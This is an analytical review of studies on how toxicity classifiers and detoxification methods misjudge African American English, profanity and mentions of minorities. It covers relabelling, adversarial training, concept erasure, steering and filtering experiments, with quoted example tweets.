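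The table gives the false positive rate for AAE tweets and the share of tweets flagged in a separate sample. That sample contains 12,000 tweets from users who had reported their race in a survey, and it has no toxicity labels.

| Training | False positives, AAE | Flagged, white authors | Flagged, African American authors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 1.74 |
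| Ensemble, dialect | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 1.67 |
| AFLite third | 16.8% | 7.3% | 11.6% | 1.59 |
| Hard third | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 1.84 |
| Easy third | 19.5% | 8.5% | 16.3% | 1.94 |
| Relabelled tweets | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 1.53 |

Relabelling gave the best result on both measures, though it lowered F1 by 0.7 points on a test set that still had the old labels. Zhou and colleagues conclude that correcting labels works much better than debiasing a classifier. But on false positives for AAE tweets, relabelling beat the hard third by only one percentage point. The evidence for relabelling is stronger on tweets from users whose race was known, where the hard third increased the ratio between the groups.

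But the translation sometimes removed profanity as well as dialect. GPT-3 turned "Retweet if you fuck with this" into "Retweet if you like this", and it dropped "yo ass" from a complaint about slow texters. Both tweets then got a non-toxic label. "Oh fucking hell take a day off man" kept its toxic label, presumably because the translation still contained a swear word. The new labels depend partly on whether GPT-3 removed the profanity, so the experiment can't separate a correction for dialect from one for swearing. The classifiers that labeled the translations were also trained on the original labels. Zhou and colleagues present the method as a demonstration and warn against using it in practice.

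### Training a classifier against dialect

Xia and colleagues tried to remove dialect while the classifier was learning. Their system has an encoder, which turns a tweet into a representation, a classifier that predicts toxicity from it, and an adversary that predicts whether the tweet is in AAE. Once the encoder and classifier have learned to detect toxicity, training alternates between two steps. The adversary learns to recognize AAE, and then the encoder and classifier minimize

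α · (toxicity error) + (1 − α) · (distance of the adversary's prediction from 0.5)

A prediction of 0.5 means the adversary is guessing. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, which puts most of the weight on hiding the dialect. They trained one version on the Founta dataset and another on the Davidson dataset. They tested each version on AAE tweets from its own dataset and on 20,000 tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' collection, which they assumed were all non-toxic. The table gives false positive rates.

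| Training data | AAE test tweets | Label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | Founta | Abusive | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Founta | Founta | Hateful | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Founta | Blodgett | Abusive | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| Founta | Blodgett | Hateful | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| Davidson | Davidson | Offensive | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Davidson | Davidson | Hate speech | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Davidson | Blodgett | Offensive | 23.7% | 24.3% |
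| Davidson | Blodgett | Hate speech | 0.3% | 0.8% |

On the Founta data, the method prevented about one in seven of the false alarms for the abusive label, so most of the bias remained. Overall accuracy fell only from 81.2% to 80.3%. Xia and colleagues don't report false positive rates for other tweets, so the classifier may also have become less likely to label anyone's tweets abusive.

The method failed on the Davidson data, where accuracy fell from 91.9% to 90.7% and false alarms increased. Xia and colleagues blame the test set, which has only 49 non-toxic AAE tweets. The rise in false alarms for the offensive label amounts to about two of them. But a small test set can't explain why the method also brought no improvement on the 20,000 Blodgett tweets. A more likely cause is that almost all AAE tweets in the Davidson data are labeled toxic, which leaves the classifier with few examples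 of harmless AAE.

Further training hid more of the dialect, but after six passes through the Davidson data, or eight through the Founta data, toxicity detection suddenly became much worse. Xia and colleagues conclude that dialect can't be completely removed without harming detection. With these labels, that result would be expected even if dialect has nothing to do with harm, because words such as the reclaimed slur are evidence of both AAE and a toxic label. The sudden drop may also be a side effect of the training method, which is often unstable when most of the weight is on fooling the adversary.

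It's also unclear how much dialect information the method removed. Xia and colleagues measured this by the adversary's accuracy, which fell by 2 to 10 percentage points. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, had already found this measure unreliable. They trained a network to predict from a tweet's text whether it had contained happy or sad emojis, while training an adversary to recognize AAE. Half of the tweets were in AAE, so guessing would be 50% accurate, and the adversary's final accuracy was 49.0%. They then froze the network's encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, on the encoder's representations. This classifier identified the dialect correctly for 56.0% of the same tweets, and for 59.7% of tweets that the encoder had not processed before.

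Without an adversary, the figure had been 64.5%, so the training removed some but not all of the dialect information. Five adversaries together lowered the figure to 54.8%. The dialect labels came from Blodgett and colleagues' word-based model, and the remaining clues were often spelling and vocabulary. Tweets such as "Naw im cool" and "Going over Bae house" were consistently recognized across repeated runs. The words in such tweets were rarer than those in other tweets, which fits Elazar and Goldberg's suggestion that the encoder had too few chances to unlearn them.

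Elazar and Goldberg trained classifiers to predict emojis and to detect whether a tweet addressed another user, not to detect toxicity. But their result means that any bias left in a classifier after adversarial training may come from dialect information that the adversary missed.

### Erasing a property from a representation

Concept erasure leaves the encoder unchanged and edits the representations that it produces. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection, which works as follows for dialect:

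1. Train a linear classifier to recognize AAE from the representations. Its weight vector w gives a direction that separates the dialects.
2. Remove the part of each representation h that lies along this direction: h' = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited representations and remove its direction too.
4. Repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

For a representation (3, 1) and weights (2, −4), w · h is 2 and w · w is 20. The new representation is (3, 1) − 0.1 × (2, −4) = (2.8, 1.4), and its dot product with w is 0. Every other text also scores 0 after the same step, so this classifier can no longer tell the dialects apart. Removing dialect may take several rounds because other directions can still contain information about it.

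Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on a network that predicted happy or sad sentiment from tweets. They varied the share of AAE from 50% to 80% among the happy tweets and, correspondingly, from 50% to 20% among the sad ones. They measured bias as the gap between dialects in how often the network predicted the correct sentiment, so a gap of 0.19 means 19 percentage points.

| AAE share of happy tweets | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
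|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

With balanced data, erasing dialect hardly changed accuracy, so the network must have used other information about sentiment. When 80% of the happy tweets were in AAE, erasing dialect lowered accuracy by 17 points, to 67%. Part of this drop is the loss of a shortcut, because guessing sentiment from dialect alone would be right 80% of the time if the test tweets had the same imbalance. But 67% is also well below the 75% for balanced data, so either the erasure removed real information about sentiment, or the network had learned less about sentiment because dialect was such a useful shortcut.

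The invented example shows how erasure can take real information. If the toxic and non-toxic classes are equally large, 94% of the profane texts are harmful, compared with 17% of the others. The average profane text therefore differs from the average text without profanity by about 2u_P + 0.77u_H. Removing this direction also removes part of the signal for harm:

| Kind of text | Score for harm before erasure | Best remaining score after erasure |
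|---|---|---|
| Hateful, plain | 1 | 0.93 |
| Hateful, profane | 1 | 0.22 |
| Harmless, plain | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless, profane | 0 | −0.72 |

A threshold of 0.1 still separates the harmful texts from the harmless ones, but the smallest difference between them has shrunk from 1 to 0.22, so a little noise would cause errors. Comparing profane and plain texts only within the toxic class avoids this problem. All of those texts are harmful, the average difference between the profane and plain ones is exactly 2u_P, and removing it leaves harm intact.

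Ravfogel and colleagues used this refinement by training each dialect classifier on tweets with the same sentiment, and accuracy still fell. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) examines the same choice between erasing a property across a whole dataset and within each class of the task. It also discusses SPLINCE, a method that erases a property while preserving the covariance between the representation and the task label. For toxicity, preserving that covariance could be a mistake, because the label partly reflects profanity.

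Many rounds of projection may also remove more than necessary. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average representation. Removing one direction is therefore enough for a property with two values, such as AAE and SAE. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had found in practice that a single projection along the difference of means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of Ravfogel and colleagues' method.

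LEACE chooses the edit that changes the representations least on average:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average representation, W rescales the space so that representations vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that separates the classes, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The published tests cover parts of speech and gender, not dialect or toxicity.

All of these linear methods can leave a property that a non-linear classifier can still detect. In the table for the invented example, the four kinds of text still have four different scores after erasure, so a non-linear classifier could recover profanity perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues found the same problem when they removed gender from word vectors. After 35 rounds of removal, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. The later layers of a language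 model are also non-linear and could use what remains. *Shielded Representations* (2023) addresses this by using neural networks instead of linear classifiers to find what to remove.

### Dialect directions in current models

Erasing dialect with a linear method only makes sense if a model represents dialect linearly. In *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, an April 2026 conference paper, Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer trained linear probes and small neural networks to recognize AAE tweets from the representations of 11 families of models. Training failed to converge for five of them. For four of the others, linear probes scored between 0.91 and 0.94 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and the neural networks did hardly any better. For OpenAI's embedding models, neither method did better than guessing, perhaps because those models discard dialect before their final layer. Schröder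 and colleagues did not erase anything or measure toxicity.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used a dialect direction to change the behaviour of six open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. To get this direction for each layer, the researchers averaged the difference between a model's representations of AAE tweets and of their SAE translations. They then added it to the representations at the four layers that most affected the model's preference for one dialect over the other. With the direction added, the models chose an AAE continuation for an AAE text in 50% to 66% of cases, up from 30% to 44%.

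The study measured sentiment but not toxicity. Adding the direction raised the share of tweets with the same sentiment label in both dialects by 4 to 14 percentage points. This shows that the direction affects more than the choice of words in a continuation, but the measure only counts whether the labels agree, not whether the AAE version received the more negative one. The direction may also represent swearing as well as dialect. A language model translated the tweets, some of which contain profanity and slurs, and it may have toned them down, as GPT-3 did for Zhou and colleagues.

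None of these studies erased profanity or dialect from a current language model and then measured a toxicity probe again. With existing methods, researchers could estimate a profanity direction from pairs such as "My foot hurts" and "My foot fucking hurts", together with hateful pairs that differ in the same way. They could then erase that direction and train a new toxicity probe. Its scores for polite hate and harmless swearing would show whether a signal for harm remained. Erasing an unrelated property, such as verb tense, would show how much the editing itself reduces detection.

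## Suppressing toxicity in generated text: what else is lost

The removal experiments take away a suspected cue and measure whether toxicity detection gets worse. Detoxification allows the reverse test, in which developers make a language model less likely to generate toxic text and researchers measure what else it gets worse at. If it gets worse at AAE, or at neutral sentences about gay people, then the "toxicity" that the method suppressed probably included them.

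This inference may not hold, because a blunt method might damage any text that the model already handled badly, which often includes AAE. Also, if a method relies on an outside classifier or on filtered training data, a loss shows what was confused with toxicity in the classifier or the labels. To learn about the model's own representations, researchers need a method that acts on them.

### The cost in perplexity

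Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, compared four ways of detoxifying GPT-2 medium. They used labelled Civil Comments for training:

- **Fine-tuning** continues the model's training on non-toxic text only.
- **PPLM** trains a toxicity classifier on the model's hidden states, much like a probe. While the model writes, PPLM keeps adjusting those states to lower the classifier's score.
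- **GeDi** combines the model's probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on non-toxic text. A setting called ω controls the strength.
- **Filtering** generates ten continuations and keeps the one that PPLM's classifier finds least toxic.

They measured the damage by perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

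If a model assigns a probability of 1/20 to every token that actually comes next, its perplexity is 20. When perplexity doubles, the typical probability per token halves.

The test texts were non-toxic tweets in SAE, the AAE equivalents of those tweets, and 1,000 non-toxic tweets with words such as "lesbian" or "Muslim". Filtering leaves perplexity unchanged because it only selects among finished texts. The other methods raised perplexity on all three sets, but more on AAE and on the tweets that mention minorities than on SAE. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the SAE tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mention minorities. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on SAE, and this ratio rose to almost 400 as Xu and colleagues strengthened GeDi.

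Some of the damage comes from training on comments and testing on tweets. This could explain part of the dialect gap, because AAE tweets may differ more from typical comments than SAE tweets do. The pairs also differ in more than dialect. In one published example, the SAE version has "this guy" where the AAE version has a reclaimed slur, which a detoxified model would avoid in any dialect. The result for mentions of minorities is harder to explain in these ways, because those texts are tweets too. PPLM works on the model's hidden states, so this result suggests that its toxicity classifier had learned a direction that also responds to the names of minorities.

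Crowdworkers also compared continuations by the detoxified models and the original GPT-2 for 50 AAE and 50 SAE prompts. They found that the detoxified models strayed from the topic more often after AAE prompts. They judged GeDi's continuations more on-topic than GPT-2's only half as often for AAE prompts as for SAE prompts.

### Which texts became harder to predict

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern in a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on C4. The team also trained versions of the model on C4 after removing pages that Perspective scored above a toxicity threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the pages.

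The strictest filter raised loss, the logarithm of perplexity, by 0.17 on pages with a Perspective score below 0.1 and by 0.9 on pages with a score of at least 0.5. These increases multiply perplexity by about 1.2 and 2.5, respectively. Loss also rose more for AAE tweets than for white-aligned ones, more for Wikipedia sentences about actresses than for those about actors, and more for sentences about minority ethnic groups than for those about European Americans.

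The Wikipedia results strengthen the inference because they can't be explained by greater damage to text the model already predicted poorly. Before filtering, the model predicted sentences about actresses and actors almost equally well (a loss of 3.414 against 3.412). It predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans better than those about any other ethnic group tested, yet loss on these sentences rose the most after filtering.

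A small rise in loss is much less informative, as Welbl and colleagues prove for filters that reject finished texts. Suppose a filter accepts even the most unwelcome text with a small probability ε. The filtered model then gives any text x a probability of at least ε · p(x), where p(x) is its original probability. For a text of n tokens, the loss per token can therefore rise by no more than

−(1/n) · ln ε

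If ε is one in a hundred million and the text has 200 tokens, this limit is about 0.09, or a 10% rise in perplexity. Perplexity would therefore show little harm from a filter that rejected almost every text about actresses.

Some loss of AAE may not be a fault. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no identity and so can't safely use reclaimed slurs. That is a reason for a model to avoid writing certain words, but not for it to predict AAE grammar badly or fail to follow what an AAE speaker has said. Xu and colleagues warn that users may have to switch to standard English to be understood.

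### Human judgements after detoxification

Welbl and colleagues also combined the filtered training data with PPLM and a BERT classifier that screens the output. They generated 25 continuations per prompt and measured the share of prompts for which Perspective scored at least one continuation above 0.5. For toxic prompts, this share fell from 87% to 8% with all three methods together. Human raters also judged the output less toxic.

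Human ratings and Perspective scores agreed less on individual texts with high scores. Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, people judged far fewer to be toxic than the scores implied, and the gap widened as detoxification became stronger. After strong detoxification, most of these texts were false positives.

As generated text becomes less toxic, a larger share of a classifier's flags are false alarms, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose it catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 10% of the texts are toxic, about 9% of its flags are errors. If detoxification reduces the toxic share to 0.1%, about 92% of its flags are errors, so lowering the score further mostly means avoiding whatever triggers false alarms.

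Mentions of minorities seem to be one such trigger. Among continuations that scored above 0.5, the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of those from the original model and 30.2% of those from the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. For "muslim", the share rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. Other flagged texts had largely disappeared, so mentions of these groups made up more of what was left. The increase doesn't mean that the filtered model wrote about gay people or Muslims more often. One of the researchers checked 50 continuations and judged 34% toxic, 32% harmless and 34% unclear. Other false positives don't involve identity. Perspective gave a score of 0.90 to a description of a Belgian-style beer and 0.81 to an advertisement for a music app called "Idiot B+".

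Welbl and colleagues then used tweets in both dialects as prompts:

| Measure | Model | AAE prompts | White-aligned prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with at least one flagged continuation | Original | 72% | 59% |
| | Filtered training data | 22% | 14% |
| Average toxicity according to people (0 to 1) | Original | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| | Filtered training data | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective scored text generated from AAE prompts as more toxic, both before and after detoxification. Human raters found no clear difference, but with 100 continuations per combination and standard errors of up to 0.04, their ratings can't rule out a modest difference.

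Using 25 continuations makes small differences look large. If each continuation has a 1% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%. With a 0.6% chance per continuation, it is 14%. The gap between the dialects after filtering could therefore come from four extra flags per thousand continuations, which a few false alarms would be enough to produce.

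Filtering also made toxicity slightly harder to detect from the model's representations. The F1 score of PPLM's linear classifier fell from 0.78 to 0.73. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that probes became more accurate when training included 4chan posts.

### Whose pages a word list removes

The "original" model in this study was trained on C4, which had already lost much of the web's AAE to filtering. C4's makers removed every page that contained any word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was first compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 without this filter and compared the two versions, using Blodgett and colleagues' model to assign each page to its most probable dialect.

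| Dialect assigned to the page | Share of pages the list removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

Only 0.07% of the pages that remained counted as AAE.

The 42% may be too high, because this dialect model often misclassifies web pages and counts some profane spellings as evidence of AAE. But the gap between AAE-aligned and white-aligned pages is very wide.

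The list also removed harmless pages. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary, and only 31% of the pages fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups were about medicine, science, law or politics. The list was more likely to remove pages that mention a sexual orientation than pages that mention a race or ethnicity. In a manual check of removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

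The losses from a word list show what any method loses if it judges text by its words, so they are a useful comparison for more elaborate methods. They are not evidence of what a model encodes, because a word list has no representation of harm.

### Newer methods that edit representations

Recent methods change a model's representations directly, and what they suppress depends on how researchers select it. Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, used sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's representation x as a much longer list of features h, most of them zero, and then reconstructs x from the list:

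h = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

The function σ sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in representation space. Many of these features, like a transcoder's, respond to a recognizable kind of text, and researchers can suppress a feature by subtracting a multiple of its direction from x.

To find the features for toxicity, Goyal and colleagues fed the model a sequence of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms and recorded which features were most active, or active on the most tokens. They then discarded irrelevant features by hand, which left three to eight per layer. This procedure finds features that respond to offensive words. If the model had a separate feature for demeaning a group politely, these terms would probably not activate it, and the manual check could only remove features.

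With the strongest settings, the toxicity score of GPT-2's output fell nearly to zero, but almost none of the text was still fluent, so the low score is partly due to the text being nonsense. Gemma's output stayed about as fluent as before while its toxicity score fell to 0.11. Like Lee and colleagues' subtraction of toxic vectors, this shows that a model can stop swearing and still write well, but it isn't evidence that the suppressed features represent harm.

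Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, criticize earlier methods for attributing toxicity to single words, because toxic meaning often depends on a whole passage. They had models continue 2,000 prompts likely to provoke toxic text, and scored each complete continuation y with a toxicity classifier. Then they masked one token at a time and labelled token t toxic if

s(y) − s(y without t) ≥ δ

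where s is the classifier's score and δ a fixed threshold.

The classifier scores the whole text, but the labels still go to single tokens and depend on the classifier's errors. If the classifier reacts to "Muslims", masking that word lowers the score, and the group's name is labelled toxic. If a passage is hostile without any one decisive word, masking a single word may not lower the score enough, so the passage contributes no toxic tokens. The same can happen when a text has two swear words and either one alone is enough for a high score.

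The next step ties the method even more closely to vocabulary. For each toxic token, Singh and colleagues calculate which change in the last layer's representation would most increase the token's probability. With e_w again as the output vector of token w, that change points along

e_t − Σ p(w) e_w

which is the toxic token's own output vector minus the average output vector of the tokens the model expects. They find the few directions that best summarize these vectors and remove part or all of the representation that lies along them. The edit therefore mostly lowers the probability of words like those the classifier objected to. It cut the toxicity score of Mistral 7B's output by 38%, which is a good result for a method that suppresses words, but it doesn't show that the method found a representation of toxic meaning.

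### Whether implicit toxicity falls too

If detoxification suppressed only offensive words, hostile text without such words should be as common as before. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, report that their method reduces both. It uses influence functions, which estimate how much each token in the training data contributes to a certain kind of output, here completions that the classifier Detoxify scores as toxic. The researchers select up to 2% of the training tokens and train the model to minimize

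−Σ log p(ordinary tokens) + λ · Σ log p(selected tokens)

The first part rewards the model for predicting ordinary text, and the second penalizes it for predicting the selected tokens.

Detoxify scored the output, and a RoBERTa classifier trained on ToxiGen to detect implicit toxicity then scored the same texts. The table shows results for Pythia 1B, a small open model. Each figure is the highest score among each prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts.

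| Method | Detoxify | ToxiGen classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 0.548 |
| Training data without pages containing listed words | 0.458 | 0.450 |
| Training data without pages that Detoxify flags | 0.375 | 0.404 |
| DPO | 0.437 | 0.401 |
| RAD, which steers each word with a reward model | 0.162 | 0.286 |
| IF-Guide | 0.118 | 0.245 |

Coalson and colleagues conclude that IF-Guide identifies implicit as well as explicit toxicity in the training data. This is possible, because influence functions estimate a token's effect on the model and so could pick out hostile passages without swear words. The drop from 0.548 to 0.245 is also large.

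However, the ToxiGen scores may have fallen only because openly offensive text disappeared. Both classifiers scored the same continuations, and a slur or crude insult can still raise the score of a classifier trained to detect subtle hostility. The results for word filtering support this explanation. The filter, which uses the same list as C4, cannot recognize a polite stereotype, yet it achieved about a third of IF-Guide's reduction on the ToxiGen classifier. The methods also rank in almost the same order on both classifiers. On prompts from Wikipedia sentences about different groups, IF-Guide lowered the two scores by 62% and 63%.

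Word filtering could also have actually reduced implicit toxicity, if pages with swear words contain more stereotypes than other pages. To tell which explanation is right, researchers could rescore only the continuations that contain no offensive words, or ask people to rate them. Without such a check, the result is weak evidence that the suppressed signal covers implicit harm. It is stronger evidence that detoxification leaves some implicit toxicity behind, since IF-Guide reduced the Detoxify score by 80% but the second classifier's score by only 55%. Even this conclusion depends on the second classifier's remaining flags being mostly correct.

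Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, prompted a detoxified model with implicitly hateful text. They tested DExperts, an existing method that changes GPT-2's word choices with two further models. One of these, the expert, learned from non-toxic comments and the other, the anti-expert, from toxic ones:

log p = log p_base + α · (log p_expert − log p_anti)

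When α is 1.5, a word that is twice as likely under the anti-expert as under the expert becomes about 2.8 times less likely, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. This applies to a group's name as much as to a swear word, if the name is more common in toxic comments.

On ordinary web prompts, 4.2% of GPT-2's continuations had a Perspective score of at least 0.5, and none did with DExperts. On ToxiGen prompts, 1.5% of continuations with DExperts reached that score. Surana and colleagues call this difference a robustness gap between explicit and implicit toxicity. But they didn't run the original GPT-2 on the ToxiGen prompts, so we can't tell whether DExperts reduced toxicity more or less there than on web prompts. They also allowed longer continuations, 30 tokens instead of 20. Perspective could also miss polite hostility here and flag continuations because they name a minority.

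### Scoring with the same confounds

Surana and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective wrongly flags AAE, and Coalson and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers may have demographic biases. If the classifier that scores the output reacts to swearing, group names and AAE spellings, a method can improve its score by avoiding all of them, so the bias does more than add noise. Detoxify's score can rise sharply when a harmless sentence is written with AAE spellings, so a model that stopped using them would appear less toxic.

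The usual checks for side effects can miss this kind of loss. Singh and colleagues measure perplexity on WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles and contains little AAE. Coalson and colleagues measure it on web text after removing everything with a Detoxify score of 0.25 or more. This filter is reasonable if the scores are accurate, but it also removes harmless text that Detoxify wrongly scores as toxic, and a biased method would do the most damage to that text. They also don't measure effects on AAE separately.

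Researchers could also use perplexity to test what a method suppresses, without a toxicity classifier. They could compare how much the method raises perplexity on four kinds of sentences, such as those in HateCheck: profane hate, polite hate, harmless profanity and harmless plain sentences. If the method suppresses harm, perplexity should rise most on the two kinds of hate. If it suppresses swearing, perplexity should rise most on the profane sentences, including the harmless ones. Pairs of AAE and SAE sentences with the same swear words, or none, would show whether dialect itself adds to the increase.
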